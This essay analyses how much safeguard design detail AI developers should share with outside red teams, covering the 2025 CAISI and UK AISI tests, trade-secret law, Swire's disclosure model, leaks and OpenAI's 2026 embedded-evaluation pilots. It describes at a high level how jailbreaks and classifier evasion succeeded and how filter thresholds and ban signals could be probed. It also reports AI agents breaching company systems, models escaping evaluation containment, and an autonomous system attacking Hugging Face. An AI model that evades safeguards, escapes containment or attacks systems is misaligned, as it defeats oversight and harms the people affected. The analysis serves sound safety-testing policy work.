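A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without the secret and 40% of the time with it, and there is a 25% chance that they learn it while the model is in use. Their overall chance of success is then:

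(0.75 × 2%) + (0.25 × 40%) = 11.5%

A team that tested without the secret would report 2%, which is too low by a factor of almost six. Even if the chance of exposure were only 5%, the true figure would be 3.9%, nearly double what the team reported. The developer can only guess at the chance of exposure, but it can measure the 40%, though only by letting someone who knows the secret attack the safeguard.

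The argument against sharing a secret design detail with testers is that each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely, and the developer may honestly expect to keep it secret. That argument is weaker the longer the developer would need to respond to a leak. Testers can probably do without a threshold that an engineer can change in an afternoon, since its exposure does limited harm. But if a leak would force the developer to retrain the filter or redesign the product, at least some testers should have the detail before launch.

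The developer can also split the exercise into two stages. The team first attacks with only the information that outsiders could get, then learns the secret and continues. If the team needs 40 hours to break the safeguard without the secret but only 3 hours on a new, similar task with the secret, the difference roughly measures how much protection depends on secrecy. The team will have learned from the first stage, however, so a second team that has the secret from the start would give a fairer figure.

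### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of tests by CAISI and UK AISI. The accounts describe some of the deepest access developers had given outside misuse testers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's classifiers. Both institutes received early versions before launch. They also received systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the bare model and then adapt it to each added defence. Helpful-only versions helped them measure the model's abilities and score harmful answers precisely. Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on what the model must refuse. They could see classifier scores as they worked, so they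 could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to success, even while it was still failing.

The testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks and ways to hide a harmful request from the classifiers. Some attacks exploited features specific to Anthropic's defences. One discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking a single attack. Anthropic concluded that deeper access makes red teaming more effective, because testers can concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". It also credited long collaboration, with daily contact at critical times. It recommended using expert teams alongside public bounties.

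OpenAI describes similar arrangements. UK AISI had access to helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards and OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, which showed testers what the company counted as a violation. It could also read the chain of thought of the monitor, a model that checks conversations for misuse, to see why the monitor had missed something. OpenAI turned off some safeguards on request and disabled the system that bans accounts.

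Turning off safeguards one at a time can save a great deal of effort. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss one in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

A team that could only attack the whole system would need about a thousand attempts for each success. If it could test each safeguard separately, it would see a failure about once in ten attempts and know which safeguard had failed. Real safeguards often share weaknesses, so the team still has to test them together. UK AISI also tested the whole product and found configurations that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these.

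Disabling account bans for testers can make a flaw easier for them to find than for a real attacker. OpenAI reports that, according to UK AISI, finding a universal attack late in the project took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding it. The number of flags therefore matters as much to the risk estimate as the attack itself, and a team without inside access might not be able to count them.

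These accounts are good evidence that well-informed testers found real flaws and that the companies fixed them, but much weaker evidence that the testers found the flaws because of the information they had. Neither company had a comparison group, such as an equally skilled team with the same hours and less information. The government teams also had rare expertise, months of contact with engineers and unfinished safeguards to attack, any of which could explain part of their success. Both companies chose what to publish and had an interest in showing that cooperation worked.

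The institutes' own statements add little detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, helped its evaluations. Like NIST, the institute refers readers to the companies' accounts for the findings. It was well placed to judge whether the details were useful, but it also has an interest in continuing to receive them.

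The arrangements were voluntary, and a developer can narrow them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from UK testing before release, while selected US organisations could use it. UK AISI could still find flaws in the model after release, but the model would already have launched with them.

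## What disclosure can cost the developer and the public

When a developer tells outside testers how its model and safeguards work, rivals could learn its trade secrets, thieves could find it easier to steal or copy the model, and attackers could learn how to get past the safeguards. Dangerous knowledge that the testers draw out of the model could also spread. These harms fall on different people, so a developer may guard some details more closely than the public would want, and others less closely.

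### Who bears each loss

| Loss | Example of what gets out | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the developer selects its training data | The developer |
| Model theft | The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | The developer and the public |
| Knowledge of safeguards | The kinds of request that a filter misses | The public |
| Dangerous knowledge | A transcript with useful advice about a pathogen | The public |

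A company may keep information secret to make its system harder to attack, to stay ahead of competitors, or both. The law professor Peter Swire separates these motives in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A good method for selecting training data would be worth a lot to a rival laboratory and very little to a fraudster, while a list of what a filter misses would interest the fraudster more.

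Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could copy a developer's methods for preparing data and training a model to be safe. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The developer bears this loss, but society may lose much less, because a rival gains what the developer loses and customers may get a better product. In the longer term, though, companies have less reason to pay for research that others can copy.

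The risk of model theft comes mostly from deep access to the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who can see activations and gradients are better able to reverse-engineer a model and might even recover some of its weights. An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers lowers this risk. Written information adds to the risk mainly when it describes the developer's security systems. A team testing for misuse rarely needs to know where the weights are stored or who can open the files, so the developer can usually withhold those details without weakening the test.

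Theft of the model would hurt both the public and the developer. A thief could run it without its filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer would lose sales to anyone who used the copy, so it also has a commercial reason to prevent theft.

The developer's incentive to protect safeguard details is weaker. If criminals learn how to avoid a filter, the developer has to repair it and may lose customers, but most of the harm falls on the criminals' victims.

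Dangerous knowledge comes from the model's answers, so test transcripts can contain it even if the developer tells its testers nothing about the design. Charnock and colleagues note that transcripts may include information about specific pathogens, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. In-house teams produce such transcripts too, so any red team should store its results carefully, but this risk is a poor reason to withhold design details. A leak of dangerous knowledge is also the hardest to reverse, because a developer can retrain a leaked filter but nobody can recall a working procedure once it has spread.

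### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two main conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar test.

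Sharing a trade secret with an outsider does not end its legal protection if the outsider has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses its right in a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no such duty. A non-disclosure agreement creates the duty, so a developer can give a red team the design of a filter and still treat it as a trade secret.

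Courts do not require perfect secrecy to protect a trade secret. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given drawings of its parts to outside manufacturers in confidence. A trial judge ruled that the company's precautions were too weak to deserve protection. The appeals court reversed because stricter precautions would also have been a burden, and it left a jury to decide whether the company had done enough. Similarly, an AI developer shares details because it needs outside work, and a court would consider the burden of tighter control.

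A signed confidentiality agreement may not be enough to protect a secret. If a developer has testers sign one and then emails the full training recipe to forty people when only three need it, a rival could argue that the precautions were unreasonable. Some US courts have also held that an owner lost protection when a confidentiality agreement expired, so a two-year agreement is risky for a secret that the developer expects to keep for ten years.

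Trade secret law also has limits that an agreement cannot remove. It allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a customer who works out a model's size from its outputs has probably not stolen a trade secret, although the terms of service may still forbid it. If a tester posts a secret online, a court can award damages, but a small non-profit tester could not pay for the loss of a valuable training method. Any damages would compensate the developer, not the victims of a criminal who used the secret.

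Trade-secret law is therefore a weak reason for telling a red team nothing, because a developer can have its system tested without giving up legal protection for its secrets. The practical risk of a leak remains, and a developer may reasonably worry that testers will break a confidentiality agreement or that hackers will break into the testers' computers.

### The roadmap claim and Kerckhoffs's principle

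Developers also fear that a leak would help attackers. In its September 2024 comment to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, BSA wrote that detailed public reports could "provide a roadmap to bad actors". BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments* (2025) repeated the warning to NIST about public documentation of datasets and models. In the later comment, BSA accepted that companies may share some non-public information under non-disclosure agreements, or with regulators that can keep it confidential. Both warnings concern publication, so they apply to a red team only to the extent that it might leak what it learns.

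Kerckhoffs's principle is an argument against relying on a secret design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its full description. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, has to be secret. If a system fails as soon as someone learns its design, its owner depends on nobody ever leaking, stealing or guessing that design.

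The principle allows an owner to keep some things secret. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, observes that many people know how firewalls, packaged software and encryption work, while each owner keeps its passwords hidden. A good key is easy to change and very hard to guess. A typical encryption key has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker gains almost nothing by trying them one at a time.

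Most AI safeguards have nothing that works as well as an encryption key. The score at which a filter blocks a request is easy to change but also easy to guess. If scores run from 1 to 100 and an attacker can write requests with known scores, the attacker could find the threshold in seven tries by halving the range each time. Real attackers don't know the scores, so they would need more tries, but still far fewer than they would need to guess an encryption key. The filter's weights are much harder to guess, but the developer must retrain and retest the filter to replace them.

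### When secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to reconcile the computer security experts' slogan "no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". He sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
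| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire's categories fit AI models fairly well, though he was not writing about them. The fact that a chatbot filters questions about pathogens belongs in the public domain, since anyone can discover it by asking one. A general method for training filters is closer to open source, because other developers can use and improve it. The exact signals that trigger an account ban are a military secret in Swire's sense. A new jailbreak that works on several companies' models is a case for information sharing, because the companies need to know about it, but criminals could use it too.

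Secrecy also protects less when attackers can try repeatedly and learn from earlier attempts, whether their own or others'. Swire's 2001 draft gives the example of a pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom, hidden under leaves on a path. It may stop the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. Swire told a critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list, a forum for security specialists, that computer systems often face many attacks, and that attackers learn from each one and tell each other what they learned.

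Chatbots meet all three conditions. A user can try hundreds of phrasings in a day, sees at once when the model refuses, and can post a successful one on a forum. But a developer can retrain a filter or add a new one between attacks, which makes what attackers learned last month less useful. Swire makes the same point about defenders who fill in old pits and dig new ones.

Keeping a safeguard secret is more useful when attackers can set it off several times without learning what it detects. Account monitoring can work this way, provided that the developer does not reveal what gave the user away. If the developer bans an account seconds after a particular message, the user can guess the cause, which is much harder to guess if the ban comes two days later, after 150 messages.

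Swire's model ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers, so it doesn't measure how much attackers learn. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises Swire's paper but calls the model "semi-mathematical" for this reason. A developer can use the model to help sort its secrets, but not to determine whether keeping a particular secret is worth a 2% higher chance of missing a flaw.

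Swire's model helps with the choice between publication and confidential sharing. Swire concludes that disclosure mostly helps attackers when defenders can identify one another and somebody has the authority to put fixes in place. A developer that commissions a red team meets both conditions, because it knows who the testers are and can change its own safeguards. It can therefore get much of the benefit of outside criticism without telling the public. Disclosure helps defenders more when the people who need a fix are scattered and don't know one another, like the users of a free software package.

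Some evidence suggests that wide publication is riskier than limited disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that became fully public with attacks on flaws released through limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and to more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. But a description of a software flaw is closer to a ready-made attack than a description of a safeguard is. Both groups of flaws were also disclosed to some extent, so the comparison can't show how much riskier limited sharing is than complete secrecy.

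### Which safeguards depend on secrecy

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each safeguard works, and no one has measured them.

| Safeguard | What attackers gain by knowing how it works | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for access to sensitive abilities | Little, if the check is strong; they still have to pass it | Low |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training data | They know what to supply themselves, but the model still lacks it | Low |
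| Training the model to refuse | Ideas for new jailbreaks, though many work without inside knowledge | Medium |
| General design of a filter | A better plan of attack, but they still have to beat the filter | Medium |
| A filter's exact threshold | They can aim just below it until the developer changes it | Medium |
| A copy of the filter itself | They can search for gaps privately, as often as they like | High |
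| Signals used in account monitoring | They can avoid whatever would give them away | High |

Identity checks come closest to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle. If a developer allows only verified biologists to use a model's advanced biology features, an impostor who has read the rules still needs false credentials or a stolen account. Removing dangerous material from the training data also remains fairly effective after disclosure. A user who knows which papers the developer left out can paste them into the chat, but must find them first.

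Trained refusals are often brittle, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned, and attackers can get around them without inside knowledge. A leak would therefore do less damage to these safeguards than the developer might expect. It would do more damage to a model that has withstood months of attack by people who didn't know how its developer trained it.

Filters only partly depend on secrecy. Anthropic published the general design of its classifiers, which stopped nearly everyone in its public challenge, but no participant had a copy of them. An attacker with a copy could test millions of phrasings on a private computer without the developer noticing. Otherwise, the attacker has to use the live product and risk a ban with each attempt. UK AISI's testers triggered many moderation flags at OpenAI, which suggests that this risk can add considerable protection.

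A developer can't tell whether a safeguard meets Kerckhoffs's principle until someone who knows its design attacks it. So the claim that details give attackers a roadmap is a better argument against publishing them than against giving them to a red team. A developer that expects a safeguard to fail once attackers understand it has a particularly good reason to let trustworthy people study and attack it.

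### Known leaks

Most incidents on record in 2026 involve people other than testers. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials accused an OpenAI engineer of planting it to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

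The engineer, who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Prosecutors have not proved the charge, and the complaint does not specify what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. But the case shows a limit of keeping details in-house, because a microphone in a meeting room could pick up employees discussing a safeguard that the company had never described to any outsider. OpenAI had also previously dismissed researchers whom it accused of leaking.

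*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in October. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral was not a red team that Anthropic had given design details under contract.

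The agents reached some information in Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay details and workplace messages on Slack, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that the agents had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Nothing public indicates that the messages contained safeguard details, though workplace messages are an obvious place to find them. The incident also shows that suppliers with no role in testing can expose a developer's information.

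Outside testers can cause problems other than leaks. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. Developers should count such containment failures among the risks of using outsiders, but nobody leaked a secret in this case, so it is not evidence that outsiders can't keep confidences.

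As of early December 2026, there is no known public case of a commissioned red team leaking a developer's design details. Charnock and colleagues also consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely. But few teams have had deep access so far, and a developer might keep a leak quiet or never trace it to its source. If each exercise had a 1% chance of a leak, a run of 100 exercises would still pass without one more than a third of the time:

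0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

It would take about 300 leak-free exercises to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, and that assumes someone would notice every leak.

The larger number of cases involving employees does not show that testers are more trustworthy. Suppose 2,000 employees and 20 testers know a secret, and each person is equally likely to leak it. Employees would then account for 99% of leaks because there are more of them, and adding the testers would raise the total risk by only 1%. The real increase could be larger, because the testers' organisation may store the details on its own computers, which thieves could also target.

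### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how these risks compare with the benefits of a better test. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose there is a 12% chance that a new model has a serious flaw in its safeguards. A red team without design details would find the flaw 30% of the time, and a team with them would find it 60% of the time. The chance that a serious flaw exists and the team misses it is then:

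without details: 12% × 70% = 8.4%

with details: 12% × 40% = 4.8%

Disclosure cuts the chance of a missed flaw by 3.6 percentage points. Suppose it also creates a 1% chance of a leak. Let H be the average harm to society from a missed flaw and L the average cost to society of a leak. Sharing breaks even when:

3.6% × H = 1% × L

L = 3.6 × H

Sharing is therefore worthwhile for society unless a leak would cost more than 3.6 times as much as a missed flaw.

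The developer's calculation is different if it bears only 5% of the harm from a missed flaw but the whole cost of a leak:

3.6% × 5% × H = 1% × L

L = 0.18 × H

A developer that acts only in its own interest will stop sharing a detail when the loss from a leak exceeds 0.18 times the harm. Society's limit is 20 times higher, so between the two limits the developer will keep the detail secret even though sharing it would benefit society.

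Suppose a missed flaw would cost society $1 billion and a leak would cost the developer $500 million. Sharing prevents an average of $36 million in harm and adds $5 million in expected leak costs, so society gains $31 million. But the developer bears only 5% of the harm, so it saves $1.8 million, loses $5 million, and refuses to share. It would share if it had to bear more than about 14% of the harm, or if better protection reduced the chance of a leak to below 0.36%. Liability for misuse and secure testing could both make developers more willing to share.

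The assumption that the developer bears the whole cost of a leak fits some secrets better than others, so the next table varies the developer's share. The last two columns show how high the cost of a leak to society can be, as a multiple of H, before each party would stop sharing.

| What leaks | Developer's loss compared with society's | Limit for society | Limit for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
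| A training method that rivals can use | 5 times as large | 3.6 | 0.036 |
| A secret whose loss hurts only the developer | The same | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Details that help criminals avoid a filter | 5% as large | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Instructions that help make a weapon | 1% as large | 3.6 | 18 |

When a commercial secret leaks, the developer can lose more than society does because rivals and customers benefit. This makes the developer far too reluctant to share such secrets. But a selfish developer would share dangerous knowledge too freely, because other people would suffer most of the damage. A rule that simply encouraged more disclosure would therefore improve decisions about commercial secrets but could worsen decisions about hazardous transcripts.

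The result depends heavily on how much the details help the testers, which nobody has measured well. If the details raised the testers' chance of finding the flaw from 30% to only 35%, disclosure would cut the chance of a missed flaw by 0.6 percentage points, and society's limit would fall from 3.6 to 0.6.

The calculation also leaves out what the developer learns for its next model, the time employees spend briefing testers, and the effect a leak could have on later models that use the same filter. It assumes the developer fixes every flaw the team finds, which overstates the benefit if a launch is a week away. And averages are a poor guide when one outcome is a catastrophe, because many people would accept a fairly high chance of losing a trade secret to avoid a small chance of an epidemic.

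Finally, the calculation treats disclosure as a single choice, but a developer can decide about each detail separately. It might give the whole team the filter's error rates, let two members examine the filter, and tell nobody how it selects its training data. If the error rates alone raised the chance of finding the flaw from 30% to 50%, they would provide two-thirds of the benefit in the original example, and leaking them would probably do much less damage than leaking the filter.

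## Sharing details under protection, and who controls the findings

A developer can share a design detail and still keep the chance of a leak low, for instance by letting testers read a document in its office without taking a copy. In the break-even example, the developer would start sharing once that chance fell from 1% to below 0.36%. But the contract for these protections often also covers what the testers may publish, so a developer that grants deep access can also gain more control over whether unfavorable findings are published.

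### Ways to protect a detail

Each measure in the table leaves a gap, so a developer will normally need several.

| Measure | Leak it mainly limits | What can still get out | Use with leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Theft of the weights | Facts that testers infer from outputs | Common |
| On-site reading room | Copies of documents and code | Whatever testers remember | On-site work is part of OpenAI's 2026 pilots |
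| Secure enclave | The weights and the testers' questions | Whatever the agreed output reveals | Early trials |
| Least privilege and logs | Secrets that a tester doesn't need | Secrets that the tester does need | OpenAI's 2026 pilots limit access by task |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Deliberate disclosure | Accidental leaks and thefts | Standard at OpenAI |
| Attestation | The evidence behind a statement | The statement itself | Part of a 2026 OpenAI agreement |

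With an interface, the model stays on the developer's servers and testers send it instructions over a network. This is the usual form of structured access. Charnock and colleagues say it can include some grey-box and white-box tools without giving testers the weights. The developer has to build and secure each tool, and testers can't use a method that the interface doesn't support, so a team with a new way of searching a model's internals may have to wait. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints through an interface. It also offered "zero-data retention" where testers needed it, which normally means the company does not store their prompts or the model's answers.

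Testers also have to trust that the system behind the interface is the one they meant to test. UK AISI, for example, tested an earlier setup of GPT-5.5 and reported a serious flaw in it, but did not get to check the final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is fair as a comment on the final safeguards, but a little overstated given the earlier test.

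A reading room suits documents, source code and test transcripts. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use such rooms, along with escorts and background checks. A reading room protects long secrets much better than short ones, because nobody can memorise billions of weights but anyone can remember that a filter blocks requests scoring above 72. It is a poor place to run an automated attack, since the developer's staff have to supervise the visitors, who may have to leave their own software and computers behind. The team can use the room to find out which weaknesses the developer already knows about, then attack them through an interface.

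A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. The developer loads the model, the testers load their questions, and only an agreed result, such as a score, comes out. This protects the testers as well as the developer. A developer that could read the questions might train on them, even by accident, and its next model would score better without being any safer. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum describe such a guarantee, writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

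MINT Research also describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. That speed is encouraging for a fixed list of questions, but a red team reads each answer before choosing its next attack. A biologist also can't judge whether a dangerous answer is correct if the enclave releases only a score. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require all participants to be online at once. For now, these tools suit standard tests better than searches for jailbreaks.

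Least privilege means giving each tester only the details that person's work requires. A developer can combine it with accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which files. If 12 testers each know the same four secrets, there are 48 chances for a tester to leak a secret, compared with 12 if each tester knows only one. But some flaws are visible only to someone who knows two things. CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent by combining a conventional software attack with an attack on the AI agent, which would have been harder if separate people had held the relevant details. Logs can also reveal to the developer what the testers suspect before they are ready to report it.

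Testers can still get a lot of access when developers limit it by task. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data.

A non-disclosure agreement works mainly through the threat of a lawsuit. It is cheap and does not rule out any particular test, but it can restrict what testers say afterwards. The broad sample clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 treat a tester's own results and the terms of the contract as confidential. One clause requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. A model's outputs remain confidential if OpenAI has not released the model by the planned publication date. Another clause ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets.

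An attestation is the developer's formal statement that something is true, often a yes or no answer to a tester's question. Testers might ask whether any filter misses more than 5% of harmful requests in a language the product supports. Answering "no" reveals very little, but the testers can't see how the developer measured the rate or whether its test requests were any good. OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its own had the same weakness. A developer could make its attestations more believable by letting testers check the evidence for a few of them, chosen at random after it has answered. It would not know in advance which answers testers would check, much as the auditors in Gujarat did not know which readings someone would repeat.

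### Redaction, delay and veto

Suppose testers discover that a fraud filter stops scanning a conversation after the 40th message, and that 11 of their 40 attempted scams then succeed. The developer might want to redact the message limit, so that the report gives only the 11 successes, or delay the report until it has repaired the filter. It might also want to veto the conclusion, so that readers never learn the filter failed.

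Redacting or delaying a red team's findings can protect the public from criminals, but letting the developer veto the conclusion mostly protects the developer. A delay with no deadline amounts to a veto, though, as does a redaction that removes so much evidence that readers have no reason to believe the rest.

Vetoes can also make the remaining reports misleading, even if every word in them is true. Suppose ten teams each test a different safeguard and four find serious failures. If the developer blocks three of those four reports, readers see seven reports, of which one describes a failure:

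with all reports: 4 / 10 = 40%

with three blocked: 1 / 7 ≈ 14%

If the blocked teams are allowed to say that an unpublished report exists, readers know that between one and four of the ten safeguards failed. This range is much less precise than the full results, but it prevents readers from taking 14% as the true failure rate. The right to disclose a restriction is therefore useful even when the restriction is justified.

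OpenAI's 2025 clause on written approval does not limit the company's reasons for refusing. Its check for accuracy leaves more room for judgment than its check for confidentiality, because a developer and a tester can agree on every number and still disagree about what the numbers mean. METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, have both published reports after such a review, so OpenAI does not block every report. Outsiders can't tell how many it has blocked, if any, because the clauses make both the results and the contract terms confidential.

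### What OpenAI promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already pledged employee-level access to embedded evaluators. Altman's promise followed an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes. The attack was a failure of control with no human attacker, which helps explain why the programmes that followed have mostly concerned misalignment.

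Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as just before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On the same day it published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. In the area that directly covers misuse, OpenAI wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent the model from giving people extra help with cyber attacks or biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

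The same document calls for outsiders to assess OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check the evidence and whether employees had followed the conditions in the safety case. Such checks could also help with misuse, because a filter that works in tests offers little protection if the team running the product switches it off to save money, and only someone who can see the company's operations would notice.

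Under the principles, developers get time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, and they may request redactions. The right to request redactions is weaker than the approval clause in the 2025 contracts. How much weaker depends on who decides when the assessor disagrees, which is left to individual contracts.

### What the November agreements allow

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is to study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models,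 is to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair given who will use the results.

None of the four is assigned to test safeguards against biological or cyber misuse by customers. OpenAI's other outside testers do that work, and OpenAI has not announced that they will get the new terms. The agreements still matter for misuse testing because they are the most detailed public examples of what a developer will let an embedded evaluator reveal.

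Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's full terms. Transluce's staff are to spend six weeks on site from early December, using devices that OpenAI provides. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months.

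The table shows the main limits in these two agreements and what each assessor can do about them.

| What OpenAI controls | Agreement | What the assessor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of confidential facts and evidence | Apollo and Transluce | Explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions |
| Any result about internal-only models | Transluce | Give it to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
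| Publication of what employees say | Apollo | Establish the fact independently, or report that OpenAI declined to attest to it |
| Requests for more access | Transluce | Publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Approval of the embedded staff | Transluce | Take a dispute to executives or the committee |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo only because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report. Apollo and Transluce can both describe the conditions they worked under, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This is an improvement on the sample clauses from 2025, which made the terms of the contract confidential.

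The ban on publishing results about internal-only models comes closest to a veto, because it applies whether or not a result contains a secret. If Transluce found that an internal model's tests had missed serious deception, while the released models were fine, its public report could cover only the released models. In a misuse test, the same rule would hide a safeguard failure in a model that customers can't reach. Such a failure is less urgent for the public than one in a product on sale, but employees could still misuse the model and thieves could steal it.

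Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NIST's July 2024 draft guidance said findings should go to someone independent of the development process who has the power to act on them, for example by publishing a deficiency. NIST dropped this recommendation in January 2025. Transluce's arrangement partly restores it, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and an assessor has no guarantee that it would publish a deficiency.

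### The dispute over scope

Several safety researchers said the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Such messages could be more useful to a misuse tester than a formal document. An engineer might tell a colleague that a filter misses a certain kind of request and will be fixed after launch, without anyone adding this to the official list of known weaknesses.

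OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. There are good reasons to start small, since an evaluator who can read every employee's messages would see customers' business and employees' private affairs as well as safety evidence, but those reasons do not explain why Altman promised more.

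The disagreement sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said such limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation. In November, OpenAI had said that Apollo's first stage would include "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". That sounds broader than part of one model's training, though "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion over what to include. Outsiders would need to see the contract to judge which reading is right.

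The public learned of this dispute less than three weeks after the announcement. Under a contract that made its own terms confidential, Apollo might have had to wait for OpenAI's permission to complain, or say nothing. But even when evaluators are free to report what they could not see, those limits may still leave the main question open.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Employees often know where the weaknesses are, and Von Arx argues that interviewing them helps evaluators find their blind spots. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to the assessors. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

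An employee with bad news about a safeguard may therefore have to let the company know about the conversation first. Even then, Apollo can't publish the information unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds other evidence. These conditions are a reasonable protection against rumour, because employees can be mistaken and may not have all the facts. They also let OpenAI see the criticism early and influence how much of it becomes public.

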